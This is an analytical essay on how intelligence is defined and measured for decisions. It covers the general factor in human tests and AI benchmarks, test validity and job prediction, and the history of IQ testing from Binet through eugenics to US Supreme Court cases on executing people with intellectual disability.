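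Chollet accepts measuring skill alone when skill is all somebody wants, as with a machine that only plays chess. He wants a measure of flexibility for machines meant to handle many kinds of problem, and for surroundings too unpredictable for anyone to specify success in advance. The owner of the laser cutter and the planners differ in much the same way. Chollet also takes seriously the possibility that human intelligence works well on tasks that matter to humans and on little else. If so, AI researchers who take it as their model are working towards a human range of tasks, not a universal one.

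Chollet would disagree with Legg and Hutter about whether a gigantic table listing a good action for every situation is intelligent. Legg and Hutter say they wouldn't care how the machine worked, as long as it succeeded widely enough. Chollet would attribute the intelligence to whatever process produced the table. A customer who only needs the answers can use Legg and Hutter's definition, while a researcher trying to build something that learns has more to gain from Chollet's.

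### A universal definition from 2026

Chen compares six existing approaches, including IQ scores, reward maximisation and Chollet's learning efficiency, and finds prediction the most promising. But good predictions are of little use to an agent that can't act on them. Chen therefore proposes the "Extended Predictive Hypothesis", which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. The definition should mean the same thing whether it is used to compare two people, two AI systems, or a person and an AI system.

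Applying the definition still requires a choice. The explorer may predict very well where sand will give way and very badly where a person's hand will move next, while the cutter does the reverse. To say which predicts better overall, a tester must again decide how much weight to give each kind of prediction, and what counts as a benefit.

Carnap's work on probability, which Chen describes as a model, also gives some reason for caution. Carnap found that some people arguing about the definition of "probability" meant how strongly evidence supports a claim, while others meant how often something happens in the long run. He thought no broader concept could cover both. "Intelligence" may be a more unified concept, but Carnap's method can lead to two definitions as easily as one.

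### A default for people who don't know the decision yet

Someone who favours a universal formula can grant that weights are unavoidable and still defend a broad default. Buyers often choose a machine before they know how they will use it, and developers release models without knowing what customers will ask of them, so they can't fit the weights to a decision they haven't yet faced. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* similarly suggests that even people who define intelligence differently will agree that broad success is a central objective for anyone who wants to make machines more powerful and useful.

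This is a good argument for having a general measure, much like the argument for having a word that means "reliable enough for almost anybody's purposes". But it defends the measure by describing whom it would help, and those planners have a purpose, which is to prepare for unknown tasks.

Not knowing the decision also doesn't settle which default weights to use. A buyer might weight every environment equally, which leaves the explorer and the cutter tied at 0.6. If the buyer then counts woodworking and metalworking shops as separate environments, and each machine performs equally well in both, the explorer's average falls to 0.5 and the cutter's rises to about 0.67. The averages change only because the buyer divided up the possibilities differently. Legg and Hutter's rule for setting weights prevents this kind of recounting, but it depends on the reference computer.

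Their default also favours simple environments, as Alexander complains. A realistic planet or workshop would take a very long program to describe, so neither would add much to the score. The formula could still be a good guide if agents that do well in many simple environments also do well in complicated ones. This is plausible, because an agent that misses simple patterns will miss them everywhere, but only tests on real machines could confirm it.

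A default is most useful to someone who has to commit early. If the planet and the workshop are equally likely, a buyer who must choose one machine now can expect a score of 0.6 from either. A buyer who can wait to learn which job it is will take the explorer for the planet and the cutter for the workshop, and can expect 0.85. Testers can help the second buyer by publishing the separate scores with the total, because nobody can recover the 0.9 and the 0.3 from a single 0.6.

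How much harm a default does also depends on which machines are available. Suppose buyers can also choose an all-rounder that scores 0.85 in both places. It beats the cutter whatever the weights are, and it beats the explorer unless open terrain has more than about 92% of the weight. Most buyers could then disagree about the weights and still choose the same machine.

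## Is there one underlying ability that serves every decision?

Buyers who disagree about the weights can still choose the same machine when one machine is good at everything. A realist about intelligence thinks this is the usual situation, because "intelligent" refers to something real that makes people, and perhaps machines, succeed at most tasks. On this view, researchers have to discover what that thing is, as chemists discovered what gold is, so nobody gets to choose the definition. If the same ability drives success at most jobs, one definition will serve nearly every decision. Blackwell's theorem still guarantees exceptions, but they might hardly matter.

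### Meanings that people discover

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that people can use a word for centuries without knowing what makes it apply. Speakers point to samples of gold and use "gold" for anything with the same underlying nature. Pyrite was never gold, even when nobody could tell the two apart. When chemists identified gold as the element with 79 protons, they discovered what the word had always referred to.

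In the same way, people who call a chess prodigy, a quick apprentice and a puzzle-solving crow intelligent may be referring to something that none of them can define. But they can do so only if these examples share an underlying nature. Putnam also discussed jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Jewellers can still call both jade, but mineralogists need to distinguish them.

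Unlike gold, intelligence probably has no single defining feature. The philosopher Richard Boyd described a looser sort of natural kind, in which many properties occur together because some cause keeps them together. Dogs typically have four legs, a bark and a keen sense of smell because they share ancestors and breed with one another. A dog with three legs is still a dog, and a vet can predict a good deal about its heart before examining it. On Boyd's account, intelligence is a natural kind if abilities such as reasoning and quick learning occur together in the same individuals for a common reason.

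The realist doesn't need a test that defines intelligence, either. In *Defining intelligence*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) pointed out that physics doesn't attempt an operational definition of a charmed quark. An operational definition specifies a thing by the procedure for measuring it, as Boring's does for intelligence. Physicists never see a charmed quark on its own, so they infer its presence from other particles. McCarthy's reason was that no law of nature gives creatures who evolve intelligence direct access to the basic components of their world. He expected the concept of intelligence to connect with behaviour only together with other concepts, such as understanding, belief and goals.

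If he is right, a realist can accept a poor match between intelligence and any one test. But physicists accept quarks because the theory predicts many measurements, and a hidden cause of intelligent behaviour needs similar support, which McCarthy's note doesn't provide. He thought defining intelligence was not very fruitful for AI, because researchers have to identify a collection of mechanisms, such as pattern matching and logical inference, and analyse each separately.

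### What mental tests have in common

Much of the support for a single underlying ability comes from mental tests. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well at arithmetic and at finding the next shape in a series. Psychologists measure such tendencies with a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated scores and 1 for scores that rise together perfectly. Charles Spearman found positive correlations across academic subjects. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) recounts that he used one of the earliest forms of factor analysis to extract a single general factor, called *g*.

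To extract a general factor, a researcher looks for the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. Suppose there are ten tests, each contributes one unit of variation, and every pair correlates at 0.4. The best total is then a plain sum, and it accounts for 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 of the ten units, or 46%. With unrelated tests it would account for 10%, and with perfectly correlated tests for everything. (Some researchers first set aside whatever is peculiar to each test and report a share of the remaining, common variation, so percentages from different studies are not always comparable.)

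Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, tested whether the pattern also appears outside the West. They gathered 97 data sets covering 52,340 people. Of these, 71 clearly produced a single factor. In 23 of the other 26, the separate factors were correlated closely enough to produce a single factor when they were analyzed together. On average, the first factor explained 45.9% of the variation, about as much as in Western samples.

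Finding a general factor in every data set does not show that it is the same factor each time, as The Psychologist pointed out. But research cited in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that general factors from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Someone who defines intelligence as *g* therefore has little reason to worry about which good set of tests to use.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a pattern in the scores, from psychological *g*, a capacity that causes the pattern. The pattern can arise without the capacity, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random 40 of them. Two tests will share about 16 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 16/40, or 0.4. Ten such tests yield a general factor that accounts for about 46% of the variation, although nobody in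 this example has any general ability.

General factors also appear in measures of personality. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* describes work in which a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in personality measures, compared with 41% to 64% for *g* and its equivalents in cognitive measures. Few people would conclude from this that personality is a single trait that people have more or less of.

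Another explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help each other grow. For example, reading builds vocabulary, which makes further reading easier. On Boyd's account, intelligence could still be a natural kind if this is true, because a real process would be keeping the abilities together. The realist can therefore drop the claim that the abilities share a single cause and still keep much of the conclusion.

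An employer doesn't need to know which explanation is right, as long as the applicants resemble the people researchers have already tested. But the explanation matters a great deal to anyone giving the same tests to a machine, because the machine's abilities may have developed separately.

### What a test score is worth to an employer

If general ability drives success at most tasks, test scores should predict how well people do their jobs. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) puts the correlation at 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity, using an analysis of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. It was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs but only 0.23 for completely unskilled ones.

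Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reduced the estimate to 0.31, mostly because they rejected Hunter's correction for range restriction. The average correlation in the original data was 0.28, and allowing for errors in supervisors' performance ratings raised it to 0.36. Range restriction occurs when employers have already turned away low scorers. The scores of the people they hired then vary less, so the correlation among those people understates the correlation among all applicants. Hunter's correction for this raised the estimate from 0.36 to 0.51.

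But these employers hadn't used the test to hire anyone. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the employers' actual hiring methods would have to correlate with the test at 0.80 or more to produce such severe bunching, but the highest correlations they could find for other methods were around 0.50. They dropped the correction, added more studies and averaged the results. For studies from this century, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives a still lower figure of 0.22, based on 40,740 people.

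In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) defend the higher estimate. State employment offices used the original test to guide unemployed people towards suitable work, so the relevant applicants were arguably the whole workforce, whose scores vary widely. Cucina and Hayes concede that the correlation may be lower for an employer who hires locally and relies on supervisors' ratings. Part of the gap between 0.51 and 0.31 may therefore reflect the difference between deciding which careers to suggest to a jobseeker and deciding which of one firm's applicants to hire.

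Cucina and Hayes also think supervisors' ratings miss much of what workers can do. In a US Army study, general ability correlated at 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers but at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency. The proficiency measure included hands-on tests and tests of job knowledge. The job knowledge tests may have raised the 0.65 figure because they draw on some of the same abilities as the general ability test. The general ability test would be more useful to an army that wants skilled soldiers than to one that wants soldiers who get high ratings.

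The value of a correlation to an employer also depends on the decision. To estimate that value, Schmidt and Hunter multiply the correlation by the spread (standard deviation) in the value of people's work and by the average test score of those hired. They put the spread at 40% of salary or more, which is at least $16,000 for a $40,000 job. The table applies their formula to an employer who hires the top-scoring half of applicants instead of hiring at random.

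The table also shows how often the higher scorer of two random applicants would be the better worker, if scores and performance follow bell curves. The last column is about the laser cutter. Suppose 80% of applicants would handle it safely, and the test predicts safe handling as well as it predicts job performance. Because 80% is below the owner's pass mark of about 91%, the owner would refuse everyone without a test.

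| Correlation | Gain per hire per year | Higher scorer is the better worker | Applicants the owner could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $6,500 | 67% | Top 27% |
| 0.31 | $4,000 | 60% | Top 8% |
| 0.22 | $2,800 | 57% | Top 2% |

A large employer could make a good profit from a correlation of 0.31, because small gains add up over hundreds of hires. The owner, who has one expensive machine and needs to be nearly certain, would have to turn away most of the people who would have used it safely.

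General ability also leaves out honesty, which the owner cares about. Schmidt and Hunter report a correlation of zero between general ability and scores on integrity tests, which employers use to predict behavior such as theft. They estimate that adding an integrity test to a test of general ability raises the correlation with job performance from 0.51 to 0.65. The size of this benefit is uncertain, since Sackett and colleagues derive estimates of 0.44 and 0.18 for integrity tests from two large reviews that nobody has reconciled. So even among people, whose mental abilities tend to occur together, a high score for general ability is little help in judging whether someone is honest.

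### A general factor in AI benchmarks

Researchers can analyse AI models in the same way, using benchmarks (standard sets of problems) instead of mental tests. Early results conflicted. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors among 29 language models, including comprehension and reasoning, as Kearns (2026) recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 models on twelve tests and found a dominant general factor accounting for about 66% of the variation. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac thought this factor reflected achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than skill at unfamiliar problems.

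Later studies mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one capability index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the largest component accounts for about half the variation. A second, barely significant component separates models good at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, from models better at vision and advanced mathematics. This component is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it.

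Release dates make these figures hard to interpret. New phones have better cameras and more storage than old ones, so the two correlate strongly across a decade of phones, even though a better camera doesn't add storage. Newer AI models are also better at many things at once. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between measured capability and release date across 757 models. If release date accounts for half the variation in each of two scores, and nothing else connects them, the scores will correlate at 0.5.

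Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove this effect. He used a public leaderboard from July 2026 and focused on the 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) that had scores on all twelve of his chosen benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variation. After he adjusted every score for release date, that share fell to 59.6%, though with so few configurations the true change could be anywhere from a small rise to a drop of about 33 points.

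Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or similar multi-step tasks, but they did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. When he predicted each of the four from the other eleven benchmarks, the plain average of the other eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the scores being predicted, and a three-factor model accounted for 81%. The three-factor model's advantage disappeared when he used a different family of prediction methods, though these fitted the data less well. A buyer interested in one of these four benchmarks could therefore learn most of what they need from a general index. However, Zhu did not test how well the benchmark scores predict success in real jobs.

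Other evidence suggests that a single index misses more than this. Krakauer finds that the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, though four models are far too few to establish a trend. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a common factor in creative work among 83 models that remained after controlling for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

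Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers must work on each ability separately, but they fund work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

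The difference matters to the realist because a natural kind exists whatever our interests are, while in the contingent world the abilities occur together because buyers want them together. If some companies sold specialised models instead, the general factor would shrink. The benchmark scores don't yet show which world we live in, and the truth may be a mixture.

### An exam and a freelance project

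People often describe AI models as uneven, and two results from November 2026 might seem to prove it. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. The same model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's.

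These two scores are compatible with a single ability, because the freelance projects may just be harder than the exam questions. Suppose a model's chance of success depends only on its ability minus the task's difficulty, with a 27% chance when the task is one unit above its ability. If the freelance projects are about 1.4 units harder than the exam questions, the same ability would produce both of Fable's scores. Epoch AI fits a similar curve to each benchmark, so the same value on its index corresponds to a different expected score on each.

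To show unevenness, we need a second test-taker who does relatively better on the harder test, as the lathe hand did in the workshop. Humans do this when compared with AI models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) added human results to a large set of AI scores. Skilled people without specialist training scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, which is worse than guessing. The best model scored 94.6%. But most people score nearly perfectly on certain abstract visual puzzles that are hard for many models. A single scale can't rank the models above the people on one test and below them on the other.

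The Policy Lab therefore used four scales. At the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge and roughly level with skilled non-specialists in agentic work, the scale that includes the Remote Labor Index. They were probably better than average people at abstract puzzles, but not better than experts. These positions are rough because the researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, and their calculations settled on one set of scales only after they added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as ordinary skilled people at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The basic reversal doesn't depend on these calculations, though, because it is plain in the raw scores.

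### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect such reversals to continue. They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and AI's pattern "strange intelligence". In their view, AI systems fail in different places from people because their structure and history are different. An image classifier may identify thousands of objects correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think one such error shows that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. They also deny that an excellent result on one type of task, such as an IQ test, shows broad ability.

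Chilson and Schwitzgebel mainly argue against the idea that all minds belong on one line from less to more intelligent. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, such a line depends on weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think no set of weights is the right one. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another model that is about equally plausible will always give a very different result.

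A defender of a single linear scale can reply that the choice of weights hardly matters when abilities correlate strongly. Suppose someone splits Zhu's twelve benchmarks at random into two sets of six and builds an index from each. The benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79, so the two indices should correlate at about 0.96. If the average correlation were only 0.1, the indices would correlate at 0.4, and the choice of benchmarks would change the ranking considerably. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this reply, since they say a linear scale loses a huge amount of information "to the extent" that correlations among abilities are weak.

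The reply works well for comparing current language models with each other. Zhu's predictions show that, among similar models, success on one type of task is quite good evidence of wider ability, though it would not be for a program built only to pass IQ tests.

It works less well beyond the models and tasks that produced the correlations. Epoch AI's index typically correlates at 0.90 with its own benchmarks, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports only 0.46 for one of them. Epoch AI would like to check the index against an unusual task that models have never practised, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. When people are compared with models, two reasonable indices can rank them in opposite orders, as the science questions and the visual puzzles do.

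Blind spots also matter more for some decisions than for others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that mistaking a strawberry for a dog is weak evidence about a system's intelligence in general, but someone who wants the system to sort fruit should still take the mistake very seriously.

### How much the choice of definition matters

In the planet and workshop example, half the machines had each ability. One word served both jobs perfectly if the abilities always occurred together, and the better single definition changed once the overlap passed 75%. We can convert a correlation into the same kind of overlap by asking what share of the top half for one ability is also in the top half for another. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.4, which is in the range of typical human tests, gives an overlap of about 63%. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks gives about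 76%. Zhu reports that Kearns found the average correlation on an older leaderboard fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he allowed for the effects of scale, and 0.48 gives about 66%.

Among people, a general measure of mental ability is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing about the job, but it is a poor substitute for job-specific evidence when the employer can get it. Sackett and colleagues estimate that general ability has a correlation of 0.31 with job performance, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers similar questions, and 0.40 for tests of job-specific knowledge.

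The definition of capability matters least when someone compares an old AI model with a much newer one, because the newer one is usually better at nearly everything. It matters more when a buyer chooses between models released in the same month, because general improvement over time doesn't separate them. It matters most when someone compares a model with a person, because the ranking can then depend entirely on the task.

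The realist's case is strongest for capability, and the benchmarks in these studies measure almost only that. A general factor in test scores can't show whether the ability comes with good aims.

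## What happened when intelligence was defined for decisions about people?

Intelligence testing began as a way to decide which children should be moved to special classes. In October 1904 France's Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission to improve the teaching of children who could not keep up in ordinary schools. Binet and Simon (1916) describe the rule it adopted in *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, an English translation of their papers. A school could move a child to a special class only after an examination had shown that the state of his intelligence kept him from benefiting from ordinary lessons to an average degree. The rule thus defined too little intelligence for one purpose, deciding where to teach a child. The commission didn't say how to examine the child, so Alfred Binet, a psychologist on the commission, worked out a method with Théodore Simon, a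 young physician.

They thought mistakes would harm children, because nobody regarded a place in a special class as an honour. Doctors' labels were also unreliable. One child arrived at an asylum with four certificates that called him an imbecile, an idiot, feeble-minded and a degenerate. The first three were technical terms for degrees of disability. A school couldn't use such labels to tell whether its teaching worked, because a child who had improved over six years might leave with a worse label than he came with if the second doctor used the words differently.

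Minton (1998), in *Introduction to "New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level"*, explains that Binet and Simon built the test by trying many tasks on children aged two to twelve, some normal and some thought to be retarded, and keeping thirty that clearly separated the two groups. The easiest was to follow a lighted match with the eyes, and the hardest was to explain the difference between abstract words such as "boredom" and "weariness".

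*New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905) shows how the decision shaped the test throughout. An examination could last no more than twenty minutes, because children tired. It involved no reading or writing, because Binet and Simon wanted to separate natural intelligence from schooling. They gave most weight to judgment, or "good sense", which they considered essential for practical life, and much less to memory. At the time, they were observing a girl whose memory was far better than their own but whom they considered plainly an imbecile.

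Binet and Simon chose tasks that agreed with existing opinions about which children were "retarded", so the test could make those opinions more consistent without showing that they were right. It also couldn't show that the children it picked out would learn more in a special class. To find that out, someone would have had to compare similar children in special and ordinary classes.

Binet held that a score described only a child's present state, not its cause or whether the child would improve. Examiners were supposed to use it alongside a medical examination and a check of what the child had learned. The score ranked children, which was enough for the practical purpose, but strictly speaking it didn't measure intelligence, because abilities can't be laid end to end as lengths can.

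### The score finds other uses

In 1908 Binet and Simon rearranged the test by age, placing a task at the six-year level if at least 75% of six-year-olds could do it. They said a child who performed like an average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight. American testers translated this as "mental age", which Minton says implied an orderly course of development that Binet had not intended.

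Henry Goddard, who directed research at an institution for feeble-minded children in Vineland, New Jersey, published a 16-page summary of Binet's 90-page paper of 1908. By 1916 his laboratory had distributed 22,000 copies of the summary and 88,000 record forms. Goddard admitted that many criticisms of the test came from people who had never seen Binet's full discussion, and presumably many people who used the test hadn't seen it either.

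During the First World War, psychologists tested about 1.7 million American recruits to help the army assign them to jobs. Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* was partly a response to the public argument that followed. He meant his claim that intelligence is what the tests test only as a narrow starting point, which later research could extend, and he regretted that psychologists hadn't chosen a more technical word than "intelligence". He noted that some competent army surgeons had scored low, but nobody doubted their value, because they had the knowledge and skill for surgery. An army choosing surgeons would therefore do better to test that knowledge and skill.

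Newspapers were alarmed to learn that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. Boring replied that this meant only that scores stop rising at about that age. By the same reasoning, he wrote, Americans were a nation of twenty-year-olds in height. But he overreached when he took children's tendency to keep their rank from the age of five to show that intelligence is largely predetermined by then. Most children also keep the same parents and live in the same sort of neighbourhood, which could equally explain their stable ranks.

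Others drew conclusions about whole peoples. Goddard tested small groups of immigrants at Ellis Island and reported that about four-fifths of them were feeble-minded. In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), the psychologist Carl Brigham used the army scores to argue that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe were lowering the nation's intelligence. Immigrants who had lived in the country longer scored higher, which suggests that the tests partly measured familiarity with English and American life, but Brigham's explanation was that recent arrivals came from inferior stock. He withdrew his conclusions in 1930. Historians disagree about how far the tests influenced the immigration restrictions of 1924.

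A 1979 study by the psychologist Robert Serpell, described in *Education without intelligence* (Gatley, 2025), shows how easily such comparisons can go wrong. English children did better than Zambian children when the test used pen and paper, but the Zambian children did better when it used wire, which they were used to working with. Neither group had an advantage with clay.

The worst use was in eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Goddard declared 3% of Americans feeble-minded and favoured segregating or even sterilising them. Thirty-three states passed laws that allowed sterilisation, and doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people in mental institutions. Indiana passed the first such law in 1907, before Goddard had brought intelligence tests to America, so the tests didn't create this policy. But they gave officials an apparently scientific way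 to identify people as feeble-minded.

Sterilising these people would have been wrong even if the tests had been perfect. A test can also be accurate enough for a school's decisions but far too inaccurate for a state's. Suppose a test correctly identifies 90% of the children who need special teaching and 95% of those who don't. If teachers refer only children who are struggling badly for testing, and half of them need special teaching, about 95% of the children the test picks out need it. If officials give the same test to everyone, and only 2% need special teaching, only about 27% of those it picks out do. A school can also move a wrongly placed child back the next term, while sterilisation is usually permanent.

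In *The Abuse Of The Tests*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) accepted that intelligence tests could help schools sort children into classes but denied that they were a "last judgment" on a child's capacity. He imagined a school that put slow eleven-year-olds in the same class as average ten-year-olds because they had the same mental age. That might improve the lessons, but someone would still need to find out what was holding the older children back, which their scores didn't show. In *The Future For The Tests* (1922), he pointed out that testers claimed to measure heredity although they began observing children at age four.

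Schools used the tests for prediction anyway. Cyril Burt, who believed that each child had an intellectual ceiling, influenced England's system of sending children to different schools at eleven. Scandinavian schools came to doubt the tests even for a purpose close to their original one. According to research that Gatley cites, staff found that an IQ score was not enough to determine which children would benefit from remedial classes, and they increasingly looked at children's families and schools.

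### What makes a test valid?

Psychologists usually judge whether a test is legitimate by whether it is valid, but they disagree about what validity means. Samuel Messick argued in a 1989 chapter called *Validity* that people validate the conclusions they draw from scores and the actions they take, not the test itself. The American professional associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement take the same view in their *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Using an existing test for a new purpose therefore requires new evidence.

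Michael Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends writing out every step from a person's answers to the final decision and checking each one. For Binet's test, the steps might be:

1. The examiner scored the child's answers correctly.
2. The child would get a similar score on another day, with similar questions.
3. Children with this score learn little in ordinary classes.
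4. They would learn more in a special class.

An immigration inspector could perhaps rely on the first two steps, but the last two concern French schoolchildren and have no bearing on who should enter the United States.

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden defend a much simpler account. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Whether there is good evidence of this and whether anyone should act on the result are separate questions. On this account, a test's validity doesn't depend on what the test is used for, just as a thermometer measures temperature for both a nurse and a cook.

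This is a technical version of the dispute over purpose-relative definitions. For Messick, Kane and the *Standards*, validity depends on how people intend to use a score, while Borsboom and his colleagues, like the realist about intelligence, start with whether the attribute being measured exists. The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same test. In Thomson's model of the mind, described earlier, test scores correlate because each test draws on many of the same unrelated abilities. An employer could use the total score to predict job performance, and that use could be valid under the *Standards*. But Borsboom and his colleagues would have to deny that the test validly measures general intelligence, because in this model no such attribute exists to cause the scores.

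The history of testing is a strong argument for tying a test's validity to its use. People who are told only that a test is valid may assume they can use it for anything. Even a perfect measure of reasoning wouldn't show which children should attend a special class, because that also depends on what happens in the class.

The best argument for the causal account is that a prediction can fail when nobody knows why it worked. Suppose a school finds that children with many books at home get better marks, and starts counting books instead of testing children. The count may predict marks well until parents hear about it and fill their shelves. A school that knows what causes its scores has a better chance of foreseeing such failures. Causes matter to the other side too, because the natural objection to Brigham's conclusions is that unfamiliarity with English lowered the immigrants' scores.

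Much of the disagreement is about the word "validity". Borsboom and his colleagues can accept that each use needs its own justification, and Messick's followers can count evidence about causes as evidence for an interpretation. An employer who only wants a prediction can often ignore whether the attribute exists, but someone who tells a child or a court what a person is has to consider it. Boring's definition doesn't help with this, because under it an intelligence test can't fail to measure intelligence.

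### Who may be executed?

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, then called mental retardation. The justices were not persuaded that executing them would do much to serve the death penalty's purposes of deterrence and retribution. Courts in capital cases may therefore have to decide whether a defendant has an intellectual disability.

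The Court turned to clinicians for a definition of intellectual disability. The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) list its three requirements: significantly below-average intellectual functioning, significant limitations in everyday skills such as communication and self-care, and onset before age 18. The Court left the details to the states, and Alabama and others treated an IQ of 70 or below as the test of intellectual functioning. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below the average of 100, and about 2% of people score that low.

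Clinicians use this definition largely to decide who needs support, while courts need to decide how much someone is to blame. Justice Samuel Alito complained that details such as whether a defendant cooked his own food have little to do with blame. English common law had addressed blame more directly by protecting people who couldn't tell good from evil. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that this protection covered far fewer people, generally those with IQs of around 25.

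Texas tried to define intellectual disability specifically for death penalty cases. In 2004 its highest criminal court asked what degree of disability Texans would agree should exempt a person from execution, and mentioned Lennie, the labourer in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*. It then listed factors for judges to consider, such as whether the person could lie effectively. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court rejected these factors because they encouraged judges to rely on stereotypes. It also objected that Texas used current medical standards for other decisions but not for this one. A definition made for a particular decision may still be a bad guide to it. Many people with mild intellectual disability can lie, so the ability to lie is weak evidence of either how disabled they are or how much they are to blame.

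### A score of 72

Florida's courts would not consider other evidence of intellectual disability unless a prisoner had an IQ score of 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall had seven admissible scores, all between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the state could not treat an imprecise score as final.

Joseph Clifton Smith's case shows how much the imprecision matters. An Alabama jury convicted Smith of a murder he had committed in 1997, and he scored 72 on an IQ test before his sentencing. The test's standard error of measurement, the typical size of its chance errors, was 3 points. The usual ranges are therefore:

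- one standard error either way, or 69 to 75, for 68% confidence
- two standard errors either way, or 66 to 78, for 95% confidence.

If chance errors follow a bell curve and the score is the only information used, there is about a 25% chance that Smith's true score is 70 or lower. But more people have true scores a little above 72 than a little below it, and accounting for this lowers the chance to about 14%.

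Alabama requires prisoners to show that they more likely than not meet the definition. On this score alone, Smith would fail. A court that considered a wrongful execution nine times as bad as wrongly sparing someone would require only a 10% probability, and Smith would then meet the IQ requirement under the same definition and with the same evidence.

Under *Hall* and *Moore*, courts can't decide whether someone may be executed from one such score alone. They must also consider the person's everyday functioning. Bobby Moore had a score of 74, with a range of 69 to 79. The Texas court had ignored the lower part of the range because he might have been depressed or not trying when he took the test. The Supreme Court held that courts can't narrow the range for these reasons.

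### Five scores between 72 and 78

Smith eventually had five scores: 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. If each test had a standard error of 3, and their errors were independent, the chance that his true score was 70 or lower would be well under one in a thousand. This is the strongest point for the justices who thought the lower courts had misjudged him. But the errors may not be independent. The Court had warned in *Hall* that a flawed test, or flaws in how examiners give it, can produce the same wrong score repeatedly.

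Alito suggested several ways to combine scores. One was to take the median, which for Smith is 74. Another was a composite score, which Alito called mathematically rigorous. It compares a person's total with the totals that other people would get. Few people score in the low 70s five times, so Smith's composite would be lower than his average of 74.6. It would be about 72 if the correlation between tests were 0.8, and about 69 if it were 0.6. His composite could therefore fall on either side of the cutoff, and none of the experts in the case had calculated it.

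The justices also cited conflicting advice about which scores to trust. Alito relied on psychologists who think higher scores are more accurate because anxiety, tiredness and faking lower a score. But practice and outdated norms can raise a score. Justice Sonia Sotomayor cited a professional association's view that when all of someone's scores are close to the boundary, the true score may be even lower.

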